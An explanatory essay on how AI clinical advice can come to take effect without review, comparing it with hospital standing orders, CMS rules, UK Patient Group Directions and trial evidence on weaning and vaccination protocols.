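# How AI Advice Comes to Be Acted On Without Review, and What Clinical Delegation Rules Show About It

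## What counts as advice, an order and a delegation

Organizations often start by using artificial intelligence (AI) systems for advice. A hospital, an insurer or a public office buys software that produces a score, a draft or a recommendation, and a member of staff decides what to do with it. In some workplaces, staff later stop checking the output, and it takes effect as if it were a decision. A gradual change in working practice is called drift when no one with the power to approve it has done so.

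Medicine openly took a similar step long ago. Doctors approve rules in advance, and nurses then test or treat patients under them without asking a doctor each time. Hospitals and regulators set requirements for this, such as who must approve a rule and who signs afterwards.

Acting without a fresh review can be safe, and sometimes it works better than review. At a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, intensive-care doctors used to decide every morning how much potassium each patient should get. *Implementation and evaluation of a nurse-centered computerized potassium regulation protocol* (Hoekstra, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2010) describes what happened when nurses instead took a recommended pump rate from a computer program after each blood test. In the first week, nurses used the exact recommended rate 18% of the time. After five weeks, the program ran potassium treatment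 without human correction more than 95% of the time, and doctors' formal involvement had dropped from 1.3 times per patient per day to 0.04. Low potassium readings fell from 2.4% to 1.7% of the total, and high readings from 7.4% to 4.8%. This was a before-and-after comparison, and nurses tested blood a little more often in the second period, so the program may not explain all of the improvement, but nothing suggests that patients did worse with doctors less involved.

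Lack of review alone is therefore a poor reason for concern, and two narrower questions matter more. The first is how an adviser's output comes to take effect unread where nobody decided that it should. The second is whether the checks hospitals built for delegation among people suit AI agents, which can place orders themselves.

### The terms

An advisory output is a recommendation, score or draft that is meant to inform a person's decision and has no effect until that person acts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, makes a similar distinction. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that advises clinicians falls outside regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that it supports the clinician's judgment rather than replacing or directing it. Another is that it lets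 clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails this second criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The criteria concern what the maker intends the software to do, so a product can meet them and still be used on a ward where nobody reviews the basis of its recommendations.

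An order is an authorized clinician's instruction that permits others to test or treat a particular patient. A standing order is one that clinicians approve in advance and that staff may carry out for any patient who meets stated conditions, without first asking a doctor. A protocol is a written set of steps and decision rules for a clinical task, and it works as a standing order when staff may start it themselves. *Physician's Orders*, a legal guide from Louisiana State University, gives the example of a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, where a nurse identifies the disease and then gives the antibiotic that the national protocol lists for it, on the authority of the clinic's medical director. A 2012 rule in the Federal Register lets hospitals use standing orders that their medical staff, nurses and pharmacists have approved. Some American doctors still believe that federal rules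 forbid standing orders, which the American Medical Association calls a myth in *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026). It mentions strep tests and electrocardiograms as common uses.

An order set is a menu of suggested orders, and a nurse cannot begin until a clinician has chosen from it. On paper, it can look just like a standing order. It can also contain one, as when a doctor ticks a box that lets nurses replace potassium by protocol.

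Delegation means passing a task or decision to someone else while keeping some responsibility for it. The American Nurses Association (ANA) and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) set out how that responsibility is divided in *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019). The nurse who delegates stays accountable for the patient overall, and the person who takes on the task is responsible for it. That person must be competent, must accept the task, and should refuse it if they lack the training. The nurse may not delegate clinical judgment. These guidelines cover nurses who delegate to other nurses and to aides; a doctor's order to a nurse comes under other rules, but the division of responsibility is much the same. The task must also fall within the scope of practice, meaning the tasks that the law lets the holder of a given professional licence perform. Software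 holds no licence, but *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes a substitute, an "automation scope of practice" in which a hospital sorts AI tasks into tiers by factors such as clinical risk and how easily a person can verify the output.

Authentication is the dated and timed signature by which a responsible clinician adopts an order, sometimes after staff have carried it out. A cosignature is a second clinician's signature on another's order or note, meant to show supervision. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is the federal agency that sets the conditions hospitals must meet to take part in Medicare. In *"Standing Orders" in Hospitals* (2008), CMS told its inspectors that a doctor cannot authenticate an entry that he or she has no means of reviewing, such as a dictated note that has not been typed up. It also told them that a hospital cannot treat a doctor's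 failure to object by a deadline as a signature. Neither rule covers a doctor who could have read an entry but signed it without doing so.

An AI agent is an AI system that can carry out actions through software as well as recommend them. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for AI agents, contrasts them with chatbots. A chatbot asked how to treat pneumonia answers in text, whereas an agent could look up the patient's allergies and earlier cultures, calculate risk scores, and queue the antibiotic orders for a doctor to sign.

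The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the recognized right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. It argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers still give final approval.

### One low potassium result, handled four ways

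Blood potassium normally lies between 3.5 and 5.0 millimoles per litre. Too little or too much can disturb the heart's rhythm, and severe cases can kill. The table sets out four ways in which a dose of potassium might reach a hospital patient whose result is 3.1. The last column gives the usual professional position, but a court's decision would depend on the state and the facts.

| Version | Who judged the case | Who could have stopped the dose | Who signed | Who answers for harm |
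|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A nurse calls a doctor, who orders a dose | The doctor | The doctor, or the nurse by questioning the order | The doctor, soon after the call | The doctor for the order, the nurse for giving it correctly |
| (b) The nurse gives the dose under a standing order | The nurse, on whether the patient meets the conditions; the approvers had already fixed the dose | The nurse | The doctor, afterwards | The nurse for applying the rule, the hospital and approvers for the rule itself, the doctor for the patient's care overall |
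| (c) Software recommends a dose and a doctor approves it with one click | The doctor, if he or she reads the recommendation; otherwise no person | The doctor, or the nurse who gives the dose | The doctor, before the dose | The doctor |
| (d) An AI agent places the order and a doctor signs later | No person, before the order took effect | The nurse who gives the dose, if he or she checks it | The doctor, afterwards | Unsettled |

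People tend to have version (a) in mind when they speak of a doctor's decision. The nurse provides a safeguard, since CMS expects hospitals to resolve any question about a drug order before anyone gives the drug. But a doctor's order is not always a fresh judgment. *Examination of Electrolyte Replacements in the ICU Utilizing MIMIC-III Dataset*, an analysis of intensive-care records, found that orders for potassium, phosphate and magnesium clustered around 7 a.m., with a smaller peak at 6 p.m. Those times match shift changes better than anything about the patients, so some of the orders seem to have been routine, though issued in a doctor's name.

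Some real protocols work like version (b). Houston Methodist's *Therapy Plan OUTPATIENT ELECTROLYTE REPLACEMENT* (2026), from a Texas hospital system, applies only if the patient has recent blood results, a potassium level below 3.5 and a creatinine level (a marker of kidney function) below 1.5. The dose is 20 milliequivalents (for potassium, the same as millimoles) at 3.3 or 3.4, and 40 at 3.2 or below. Below 3.0, staff must also contact a doctor or nurse practitioner. They enter the order as "per protocol: cosign required". A patient at 3.1 would therefore get 40 milliequivalents without staff contacting either one. The same system's inpatient form, *Acute Care Electrolyte Replacement* (2026), provides for 20 milliequivalents at levels of 3.5 to 3.7, where the outpatient protocol allows no dose. The patients differ, so the thresholds may well have to differ too. But in both protocols somebody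 chose each number and wrote it down, and a nurse who doubts a number knows whom to ask.

Version (c) is already on sale in some form. In February 2026 Oracle described an AI product that listens to a consultation, identifies what the clinician wants done and completes the orders for medications, tests and referrals, for a doctor to review and approve. For potassium in particular, *Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care* describes a tool that recommends a dose and a route (by mouth or into a vein) to intensive-care clinicians. On past records from two sources, its recommendations would have cut the number of potassium and magnesium replacements by up to 60%. This figure reflects only what the tool would have advised, so it doesn't measure how the patients would have fared or how closely a busy doctor would have read the advice.

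One of the tasks that Jiang and colleagues wrote for testing agents comes close to version (d). The agent must check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below a threshold, order 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 of shortfall. With the threshold at 3.5, our patient gets 40 milliequivalents, the same dose as under the Houston outpatient protocol. At a level of 2.9, the formula gives 60, while the Houston nurse gives 40 and calls someone. The sample instruction contains no kidney check and no level at which the agent has to call someone. The task is meant to test whether the software can use a records system, so it would be unfair to read it as a treatment policy. A clinician also starts the task with an instruction about one patient. If the agent acted on every result as it arrived, without that instruction, the arrangement would be version (d).

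A doctor who signs afterwards may catch a mistake too late. *PhysicianBench* (2026), another test of agents in a simulated records system, describes a failure by an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found all the right records for a 69-year-old woman with a hormone deficiency, but then confidently changed her diagnosis to a different form of the disease and recommended a drug that she did not need and that can itself lower potassium. Under version (d), she could have been taking the drug before any doctor saw the mistake. This is one illustrative failure, so it gives no error rate, and newer models have appeared since. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, treats drafting an order for approval and placing it as different levels of agency, and argues that human oversight means most when it comes before an action with serious or irreversible consequences.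 *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define how to allocate accountability when AI-supported action contributes to harm.

The timing of the signature is a bad guide to who decided. In version (a), the doctor decides the dose by phone and may sign after the patient has had it. Version (c) is the only one of the four where the signature always comes first, but it is also the one where a signature can most easily hide that nobody judged the case.

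### Authority granted and authority gained by habit

The nurse in version (b) acts on authority granted openly in a document that states the conditions and the dose. Named people approved the document and can withdraw it.

A year into version (c), the doctor has approved several thousand recommendations and no longer reads them. A rule inside the software now determines the patient's treatment, much as the protocol did in (b). Yet no document grants the software that role, and according to the hospital's records a doctor decided every case. In the terms above, the doctor still has formal authority, but real authority has passed to the software by habit.

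*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts clinical AI into five levels, from information only to autonomous management. Version (c) is at the middle level, "human-confirmed execution", which requires explicit, informed authorization of each case. Version (d) is one level higher, where the system acts without anyone authorizing that case at the time. A doctor who approves without reading still authorizes each case explicitly, but the authorization is no longer informed. On this reading, the arrangement no longer meets the requirement for the middle level, though no software update or hospital decision caused the change.

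*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) concerns research teams, but its test for substantive approval also applies outside research. Approval is substantive only if the person giving it can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Without those powers, the checkpoint risks becoming a formality, and the person may be blamed for outcomes beyond their control. This test seems right but incomplete, because a doctor can have all of those powers and stop using them, which is harder to detect.

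The rate of agreement doesn't settle the question either. In Groningen, the program's recommendations went through uncorrected more than 95% of the time, which on its own could mean that the staff were following them without thinking. But the medical directors and staff of both units had approved the program beforehand. It called for a doctor when potassium fell below 2.8 or rose above 6.0, and it recorded every departure from its advice. The authority in this case therefore fits version (b), even though the nurses were following a computer.

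This kind of habit predates software. According to LSU's guide, it can be hard to determine whether a doctor gave an order or the staff acted out of routine, because spoken orders in a doctor's office often leave no written record that could settle the question if a patient sues. In version (c), the record is complete, with a time and a signature for each dose, but it looks the same whether or not the doctor read anything.

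An organization's rules can also reinforce the habit. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that machine outputs can acquire authority through organizational rules, although the system does not hold authority as a person in a role does. If a hospital required doctors to explain in writing every departure from the recommended dose, but never to explain agreement, it would give the recommendations this authority without ever having discussed delegation.

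Version (d) can arise either way. A hospital might approve an agent for potassium replacement as it approves a standing order, with conditions, limits and a list of people to call. The AMA appears to want something similar. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reported that under its October 2026 framework, AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence. Alternatively, the doctors in version (c), tired of clicking, might ask to approve the day's orders in one batch at the end of the shift.

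## How standing orders let staff act without asking a doctor

Under a standing order, a nurse has to judge only whether a patient meets the order's criteria. American hospitals that meet CMS's conditions may use standing orders, and a hospital that ignores those conditions risks its Medicare income.

The conditions appear in a federal regulation, 42 CFR 482.24(c)(3). According to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021), a hospital may use standing orders, order sets and protocols only if:

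1. its medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders have reviewed and approved them;
2. it can show that they are consistent with nationally recognized, evidence-based guidelines;
3. the same three groups regularly review whether they are still useful and safe; and
4. the practitioner who gave the order, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, promptly dates, times and authenticates it in the patient's record.

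A practitioner here is a doctor or another clinician, such as a nurse practitioner, whom state law and the hospital allow to write orders. Most of the conditions on standing orders apply to the document itself. Only the practitioner's signature concerns the individual patient, and it can come after treatment, so the nurse may be the only person who checks the case before the patient gets the drug.

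In 2026, the AMA described these conditions as current. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), a March update to the manual for hospital inspectors, did not change the guidance on them. A CMS proposal could soon loosen other hospital rules. Gayed (2026), in *The Emergency Training Rule Costs Hospitals $173 Million a Year*, reported that it would repeal staff training requirements for patient transfers and emergency readiness, but it will not take effect unless CMS issues a final rule.

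### From draft to periodic review

Before a hospital's nurses can replace potassium without calling a doctor each time, doctors, nurses and pharmacists have to agree on a written protocol. CMS's 2011 draft regulation would have let the medical staff approve standing orders after only consulting the nursing and pharmacy leaders. Some commenters objected that these orders often involve several professions, and the final rule (CMS, 2012) required the nursing and pharmacy leaders to approve them too. A head of nursing can therefore reject a protocol that calls for more blood tests than the night shift can do.

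The hospital must also be able to show that its order agrees with recognized guidelines, though it doesn't have to copy a national template. Hospitals can therefore make local choices, such as the different potassium thresholds in Houston Methodist's two protocols. Whatever the evidence, they may not use standing orders to restrain patients or put them in seclusion.

A standing order must also state what triggers it, such as a clinical situation, a condition or a diagnosis. The trigger for a potassium protocol is easy to recognize because the laboratory reports a number. In an emergency department, the trigger is often a complaint such as chest pain, so the nurse has more to interpret.

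When a potassium result of 3.1 comes back, the nurse checks the other criteria. If the patient's creatinine is 1.8, above the limit in Houston Methodist's outpatient protocol, the standing order doesn't apply. Damaged kidneys clear potassium poorly, so a normal dose could push the level too high. The protocol doesn't authorize the nurse to give half the dose instead, so the nurse has to call someone. In its 2012 rule, CMS repeated that hospitals must never use standing orders in a way that requires staff to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice.

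Even when a patient meets the criteria, the treatment must be medically appropriate for them. No list of criteria covers everything. For example, a patient with a potassium level of 3.1 might have started a drug yesterday that raises it. A nurse who notices this should stop and ask, even though the patient meets every criterion. A good standing order therefore depends on nurses who can recognize such exceptions.

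After giving the dose, the nurse enters the order in the patient's record as soon as possible. CMS expects the record to include the standing order itself, so that a later reader can see what the nurse was allowed to do.

Before 2012, federal rules gave practitioners 48 hours to authenticate a spoken order with a signature where state law set no deadline. CMS dropped that limit and left the timing to hospitals and states, though it rejected a commenter's request to remove the word "promptly". One hospital association wanted a fixed deadline, arguing that a timely signature makes the doctor answer for the medical need, confirms that staff carried out the order correctly, and documents that the doctor looked at the record. CMS sided with most commenters, who said the deadline burdened hospitals without making patients safer.

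Another commenter argued, in what seems the best point of that exchange, that the 48-hour rule did nothing for safety and that safety depended on the nurse immediately reading the order back to the doctor. Reading back catches a mistake before the patient gets the drug. Under a standing order the nurse has nobody to read back to, so she or he has to catch mistakes by comparing the patient with the written criteria.

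A late signature still has some use if the doctor is free to withhold it. The responsible practitioner must be able to change, cancel or refuse to sign an order that the patient didn't need, and the record must show any such decision. That decision can't remove potassium already in the patient's blood, but it can prevent the next dose and point to a fault in the protocol. CMS doesn't require a later signature for flu and pneumococcal vaccines, which nurses may give under a doctor-approved policy after checking for contraindications.

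Hospitals also have a financial reason to collect signatures. CMS warned in 2012 that some insurers, including Medicare, might not pay for services that staff provide under standing orders. The AMA advises that, for Medicare to pay, the hospital must tie each service to an authorized treating clinician and document that the individual patient needed it. A hospital could therefore follow up on every missing signature to protect its income without learning whether the doctors had looked at the cases.

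The last step is a periodic review, and once a year is enough. Reviewers check whether guidelines have changed, whether the order has led to any preventable harm, and whether staff have followed it as written. Through the last check, they can detect gradual departures from the protocol. If nurses on one ward have begun to treat patients at 3.6 when the protocol stops at 3.5, the hospital should either change the threshold or retrain the nurses.

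Federal inspectors ask a nurse to describe a typical case and what he or she would do, then compare the answer with the written protocol. They also check a sample of records to confirm that a responsible practitioner authenticated each order, but the interview is the better test of whether practice matches the protocol.

### The dispute of 2008

Emergency departments let nurses start treatment long before federal rules clearly covered the practice. In Relias Media's *CMS guidance, SIG response cast doubt about propriety of some standing orders*, Jedd Roe, medical director of a Michigan emergency department, described 30 years of established practice. Nurses gave acetaminophen to feverish children or aspirin to patients with chest pain, under protocols their hospitals had approved.

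Pat Adamski, who directed the standards interpretation group at the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, said in *CMS memo OKs use of standing orders* (2008) that the commission had long required an order for the specific patient before anyone could start a protocol. She added that the commission had known this was a problem, particularly in emergency departments and in units with newborns. Daily practice had therefore conflicted with the formal rule for years, though this was not quite drift, because the hospitals had approved their protocols openly.

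CMS escalated the conflict on February 8, 2008, when it issued new guidance to its inspectors. In a note, CMS wrote that starting a standing order for drugs that a hospital's medical staff had already approved still "requires an order from a practitioner responsible for the patient's care". Shortly before, the Joint Commission had told a Texas children's hospital that nurses who gave drugs under protocol were breaking its standard on medication orders.

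Later that year, CMS wrote that standing orders could harm patients if hospitals routinely expected nurses to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice. A hospital could use a protocol to save money by doing without a doctor, and requiring a doctor's order for each patient prevents that.

Requiring individual approval can also prevent treatment. At a children's hospital in Cincinnati, nurses at triage, the first assessment on arrival, had offered acetaminophen or ibuprofen to children who met set criteria for pain. The hospital's executives stopped this after the Joint Commission's statement. Joe Luria, the emergency department's medical director, told Relias Media that the department had been screening children for pain or fever, and documenting any medicine given, more than 80% of the time, and that this fell to zero after the change. Staff still asked about pain, but they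 stopped offering the drugs because getting individual approvals would have interrupted a busy triage desk. This is one director's account of one hospital, and the figure doesn't measure how much longer the children were in pain, but the extra approval doesn't seem to have led to more careful decisions there.

Two associations of emergency physicians and the Emergency Nurses Association wrote to the Joint Commission asking it to retract its opinion. They and their allies argued that delay was itself harmful and that crowded departments couldn't spare a doctor for each dose. Denise King, president of the nurses' association, said that state nursing boards decide what nurses may do. Donna Mason, her predecessor, argued in Relias Media's *CMS says yes, ED nurses can use standing orders* that good evidence supports early treatment, citing aspirin for heart attacks. She also said that emergency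 nurses are in constant contact with doctors, unlike nurses elsewhere in a hospital.

Mason's last argument is strong for emergency departments, but it supports the opposite conclusion on an ordinary ward at night, where the nearest doctor may be several floors away. Roe, who opposed the guidance, accepted that such protocols need frequent audits.

CMS relented on October 24, 2008, telling state inspectors in a memo that it had removed the February note because the note might cause confusion about whether nurses and emergency teams could start necessary treatment in time. Staff still had to enter the standing order in the record, much as they would a spoken order, and the patient's doctor still had to sign it, but CMS said the timing of this paperwork "should not be a barrier" to timely care.

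One trade report on the memo had the subheading "Physician's signature no longer required", which was wrong. In the same report, Barbara Tomar of the American College of Emergency Physicians explained that the dispute had been only about when the doctor must document the order.

The memo settled the timing but left most other questions open. CMS promised to work with the professions on definitions and safe practice, and in October 2011 it proposed the conditions that became 42 CFR 482.24(c)(3). The final rule took effect on July 16, 2012. It was part of a package meant to cut the cost of regulation, and CMS estimated that the standing-order provision would save hospitals $90 million a year. Hospital representatives strongly supported the package, but physician groups mostly disagreed with its staffing proposals, which they saw as an endorsement of replacing doctors with nurses.

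One commenter on the 2012 rule feared that staff would carry out standing orders in good faith with no doctor's order behind them. CMS replied that "first and foremost, there must be an initiating order" from an authorized practitioner for the particular patient. This appears to bring back the note that CMS had withdrawn four years earlier, but the same reply refers to standing orders "initiated by authorized staff". *Revised Appendix A, Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals* (2013) updated CMS's guidance to inspectors, and the guidance now in force allows a nurse to start treatment without a prior order for that patient.

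In *CMS memo OKs use of standing orders*, Adamski had already described a way to reconcile the two positions. If the hospital has approved the protocol and the task is within the nurse's scope of practice, the nurse can start, and the order to start may go on the chart afterwards. Each patient then has a doctor's order, though the doctor may give it after the dose.

### Who can start the treatment

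After several years of discussions with hospitals, CMS concluded that they had no agreed meaning for "standing order", and it set criteria instead of defining the term. Hospitals use "standing order", "protocol" and "order set" almost interchangeably, so they could easily avoid a rule that depended on the label by retitling a form.

The regulator therefore classifies a document by what it lets staff do. If staff who may not write orders can use it to start treatment before a practitioner has ordered that treatment for the patient, the hospital must meet the conditions for standing orders, whatever it calls the document. Those conditions do not apply to an order set that is only a menu, because the doctor remains free to use it, alter it or write an order from scratch.

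Before a hospital adds a box for nurse-started potassium replacement to an order set, it must review and approve the protocol behind the box as a standing order. If it skips that step, a doctor ticking the box does not make up for the missing approval.

The test works well for paper forms and nurses, but it doesn't measure how much thought went into the doctor's choice. In the 2008 memo, CMS noted that some order sets include a standard combination of drugs and actions that staff follow unchanged whenever a doctor selects it. A doctor who selects such a combination makes one decision and may not think about each item.

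The memo also reduced the number of signatures required. CMS had at first wanted one on every page of a printed order set, but now accepted one on the last page, with initials on any other page where the doctor had made selections or changes. It didn't require initials beside every ticked box. An electronic order set needed only a single authentication of the final order. This was a reasonable cut in paperwork, but it means one signature can cover a long list of orders. CMS also allowed rubber stamps if only the doctor concerned used them, although Medicare would not accept them for payment.

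Some doctors may approve software's potassium recommendations with one click, having stopped reading them. Nothing starts before the click, so under the functional test each dose is the doctor's own order, and the conditions for standing orders don't apply to the software's dosing rule. If the hospital printed the same rule on a card and gave it to the nurses, the rule would need evidence, regular review and approval from three groups. The card would be subject to stricter conditions than the software, though in both cases no doctor considers the patient before the dose.

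### Where the checks fail

A standing order fails if its criteria are vague. If a protocol tells nurses to replace potassium "when low", each nurse has to decide what counts as low, and two patients with the same result may get different treatment. The nurse then either makes a decision that belongs to a doctor or calls one every time, which the protocol was meant to make unnecessary. Luria's description of a sound triage protocol is a useful minimum. Such a protocol names who may give medicines, which ones they may give, the criteria for giving them, and the range of doses.

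Precise criteria can also be wrong, but their mistakes are easier to find. If a threshold of 3.5 is too high, the reviewers can see it in the order and change it for everyone.

Overdue reviews are harder to notice. The federal regulation requires "periodic and regular" review but sets no expiry date for a standing order. A hospital that misses its review is breaking the rule, and an inspector may catch it, but until then staff can keep using the order. A nurse who does so may have no way of knowing that the guidelines it is based on have changed.

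The signature requirement can fail because the order goes to the wrong doctor. Salem Health, a hospital system in Oregon, described this problem in a notice to its doctors. One of its most common orders is "replace potassium per protocol". The doctor who writes it doesn't know whether the patient will need any potassium. If the patient's level falls hours later, a nurse gives a dose and the computer creates a new order for a doctor to sign. The computer used to send that order to the doctor who wrote the original one, who had often gone home. Unsigned orders piled up under the names of doctors who didn't know about them and were then marked as delinquent.

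The regulation lets the ordering practitioner sign, so this arrangement could formally comply if the signature came promptly. But it was nearly useless as a check, because the person who received the order was no longer looking after the patient. Salem Health's doctors' council on computer systems voted unanimously to send each new order to the attending doctor, who is in charge of the patient's care at the time.

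Some doctors then refused to sign orders they hadn't started, which is understandable because signing someone else's order looks like taking the blame for it. But the regulation allows another practitioner responsible for the patient to sign, and Salem Health argued that the new routing protected doctors as well as patients. It told doctors they could stop any protocol they disagreed with, "but you cannot discontinue a protocol of which you are unaware".

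I think the best reason to request a signature after the event is to tell a doctor who can still change the treatment that a nurse has given potassium, which has little to do with approval. An alert that the doctor had to read would do this even better. Salem Health gave no figures on whether attending doctors caught more problems after the change, and a doctor with many orders waiting might sign these as unthinkingly as any others.

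### Patient Group Directions in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's near equivalent is the Patient Group Direction, a written instruction that lets health professionals supply or give a medicine to patients whom no prescriber has assessed. Its history is similar. British nurses worked for years under local "group protocols" whose legal basis was unclear. In 1998, a government review led by June Crown recommended clarifying the law, and Patient Group Directions gained a firm legal basis in 2000. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 now govern them.

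A doctor or dentist and a pharmacist must sign each direction, and an authorizing body such as a hospital trust must approve it. The American rule leaves the content of a standing order largely to the hospital, within the limits of the guidelines. The British regulations require a direction to state the clinical criteria for treatment, any excluded groups of patients, the dose or maximum dose, and when staff should seek a doctor's advice. A hospital that hadn't thought about kidney disease would at least have to consider which patients to exclude.

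The British rules are also stricter about who may use a direction. Only members of certain registered professions, such as nurses, midwives, pharmacists and paramedics, may do so, and the authorizing body must designate the individuals in writing. In practice, organizations keep a signed list of names, so a temporary nurse who arrives for one shift can't use the direction unless she is on the list. An American standing order may instead authorize a category of staff, such as the registered nurses on a unit, if the hospital instructs them in its use.

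Every direction must state how long it is in effect. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England, sets a maximum of three years. CMS's guidance points to a yearly review, so an American hospital that follows it will review its orders more often. But if somebody forgets to review a British direction, nurses have no authority to use it after the end date stated on it, however sound its contents.

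A British doctor, however, doesn't have to sign for each patient afterwards. The professional who gives the medicine keeps a record and is accountable for the decision to use the direction. The British arrangement therefore puts nearly all of its checks before the treatment, and doesn't include a message like the one Salem Health now sends to the attending doctor.

That may be one reason why NICE keeps these directions to fairly simple treatments. It advises against using them for medicines that need frequent dose changes or complex monitoring, such as insulin. Potassium replacement is one of the most common uses of a protocol in the United States, but it would not fit that advice well. A hospital patient receiving it needs a new blood test, and perhaps a new dose, every few hours.

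## What trials found when protocols replaced case-by-case decisions

Despite NICE's caution about frequent dose changes, many trials of protocols have involved treatments that staff adjust several times a day. The main example is mechanical ventilation, in which a machine breathes for a patient through a tube in the windpipe. Staying on the machine too long risks lung infections and blood clots, but a patient who comes off too early may need the tube again. Doctors traditionally decide case by case when to start taking a patient off the machine, a process called "weaning".

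### Weaning patients from ventilators

Ely, Baker and colleagues (1996), in *Effect on the duration of mechanical ventilation of identifying patients*, randomly assigned 300 adults on ventilators to two groups. Staff checked every patient daily for signs that they might be able to breathe on their own. In one group, patients who passed this check tried doing so for two hours. If they succeeded, an investigator personally told the doctor that the patient had an 85% chance of staying off the ventilator for 48 hours (Rubenfeld, *Weaning physicians from weaning*). In the other group, the daily check led to nothing further.

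Patients in the first group were sicker to begin with, but they spent a median of 4.5 days on the ventilator, compared with 6 days in the second group. Complications, such as needing the breathing tube again, affected 20% of the first group and 41% of the second.

Doctors in both groups still made every clinical decision, including when to stop ventilation, so the investigator's message was advisory. The trial shows how long patients waited for a doctor's judgment, not whether a nurse can replace it. In the second group, a median of three days passed between meeting the criteria and coming off the machine. A routine breathing test and a message to the doctor cut this to one day.

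Kollef, Shapiro and colleagues (1997), in *A randomized, controlled trial of protocol-directed versus physician-directed weaning from mechanical ventilation*, randomly assigned 357 patients in two teaching hospitals to weaning directed by doctors or to weaning under protocols carried out by nurses and respiratory therapists, who look after ventilators. The median time on the ventilator was 35 hours with a protocol and 44 hours with doctors directing. The evidence for this difference was borderline, since it passed one standard test (p = 0.024) and narrowly failed another (p = 0.057). About the same share of patients died in hospital, 22.3% with a protocol and 23.6% without.

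Staff in this trial still notified doctors before weaning began, and the doctors could change the plan, as Anardi explained in *Weaning By Protocol is Safe and Effective*. She also noted that nurses and therapists started weaning earlier than doctors did. The units used different weaning methods with no clear difference in results, though the trial wasn't designed to compare them. Starting early seems to have mattered more than which method they used.

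### A well-staffed unit that gained little

Krishnan, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *A Prospective, Controlled Trial of a Protocol-based Strategy to Discontinue Mechanical Ventilation*, tested a protocol much like the 1996 one in a 14-bed intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins. They divided 299 patients by whether their hospital number was odd or even. Patients under the protocol spent a median of 60.4 hours on the ventilator and the others 68.0 hours, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). In the protocol group, 36.4% of patients died in hospital, compared with 33.1% of the others, which could also be due to chance.

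The Johns Hopkins unit had about 9.5 hours of doctor staffing per bed each day, far more than the units in the earlier trials. The figure was 3.5 in the trial by Ely and colleagues, 4.0 in the one by Kollef and colleagues, and 4.7 in another randomized trial of protocol weaning. The Johns Hopkins doctors also spent about three hours a day on bedside rounds, using a printed form that made them consider each of the patient's organ systems.

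Krishnan and colleagues suggested that in a busier unit, unstable patients take up the doctors' attention, so a stable patient who can breathe on his own has to wait for somebody to notice. A protocol makes sure that somebody checks, but it can improve little where doctors already check every patient every day.

This explanation is plausible, but they called it speculation, and the trial has two weaknesses. The same doctors treated both groups, so they may have become more alert to weaning in patients outside the protocol too. The trial was also designed to detect a difference of a full day, and it found one of 7.6 hours, close to the 9 hours that Kollef and colleagues measured and in the same direction. The result is therefore compatible with no benefit or with one as large as theirs.

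If the staffing explanation is right, a protocol's value depends on what it replaces. It may help a great deal on a ward where the doctor is usually elsewhere, and hardly at all where a doctor decides promptly, so a hospital can't assume that another hospital's result will apply to it. Success under a protocol doesn't justify employing fewer doctors, either. Krishnan and colleagues argued that protocols cannot substitute for qualified staff, who also notice subtle problems that no protocol covers.

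At Johns Hopkins, requiring a doctor's approval caused delay even though doctors were plentiful. Nurses and therapists could run the breathing test by themselves, but a doctor had to order the final disconnection from the ventilator. Nurses were often reluctant to interrupt morning rounds to ask for that order. The last breathing test before disconnection therefore lasted a median of 3.0 hours under the protocol, compared with 1.6 hours for other patients, though the extra time was clinically unimportant in this trial.

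In *The usefulness of weaning protocols* (2014), Cochrane, an international network that pools medical trials, combined 17 trials with a total of 2,434 patients. On average, protocols shortened the time on a ventilator by 26% (95% confidence interval 13% to 37%), and the trials detected no additional harm. Protocols brought no benefit in neurosurgical units. That may be because the test doesn't measure what matters most for patients with brain injuries, who can breathe well enough to pass it and still be unable to keep their airways clear.

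Results varied widely between trials. The reviewers could not check whether staffing or other features of the hospitals explained the variation, because not all of the trials had considered them. The main evidence for the staffing explanation is still a comparison of four trials.

### Vaccines and chronic disease

Deciding to give a flu vaccine is much simpler than deciding to stop ventilation. In *Increasing Appropriate Vaccination* (2015), the Community Preventive Services Task Force, an American panel that recommends public health measures, drew on 35 studies of standing orders for vaccination. In the 27 studies that measured vaccination rates in a comparable way, the median increase was 24 percentage points. Standing orders used alone raised rates by a median of 16 points, so part of the larger increase probably came from other measures clinics introduced at the same time.

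Some of the studies also suggested that standing orders work better than reminders to doctors. A reminder is a form of advice that the doctor still has to act on during a busy appointment. A standing order lets the nurse vaccinate the patient at once. As in the weaning trials, patients had missed out mostly because nobody acted, and rarely because the decision was difficult.

The Community Preventive Services Task Force found no evidence of harm, but it mainly measured how many people got a vaccine, not how many avoided illness. Nurses also didn't always vaccinate when they had permission. In one three-hospital program, some staff were reluctant to give vaccines without a doctor's order, and some doctors thought a hospital stay was the wrong time to vaccinate.

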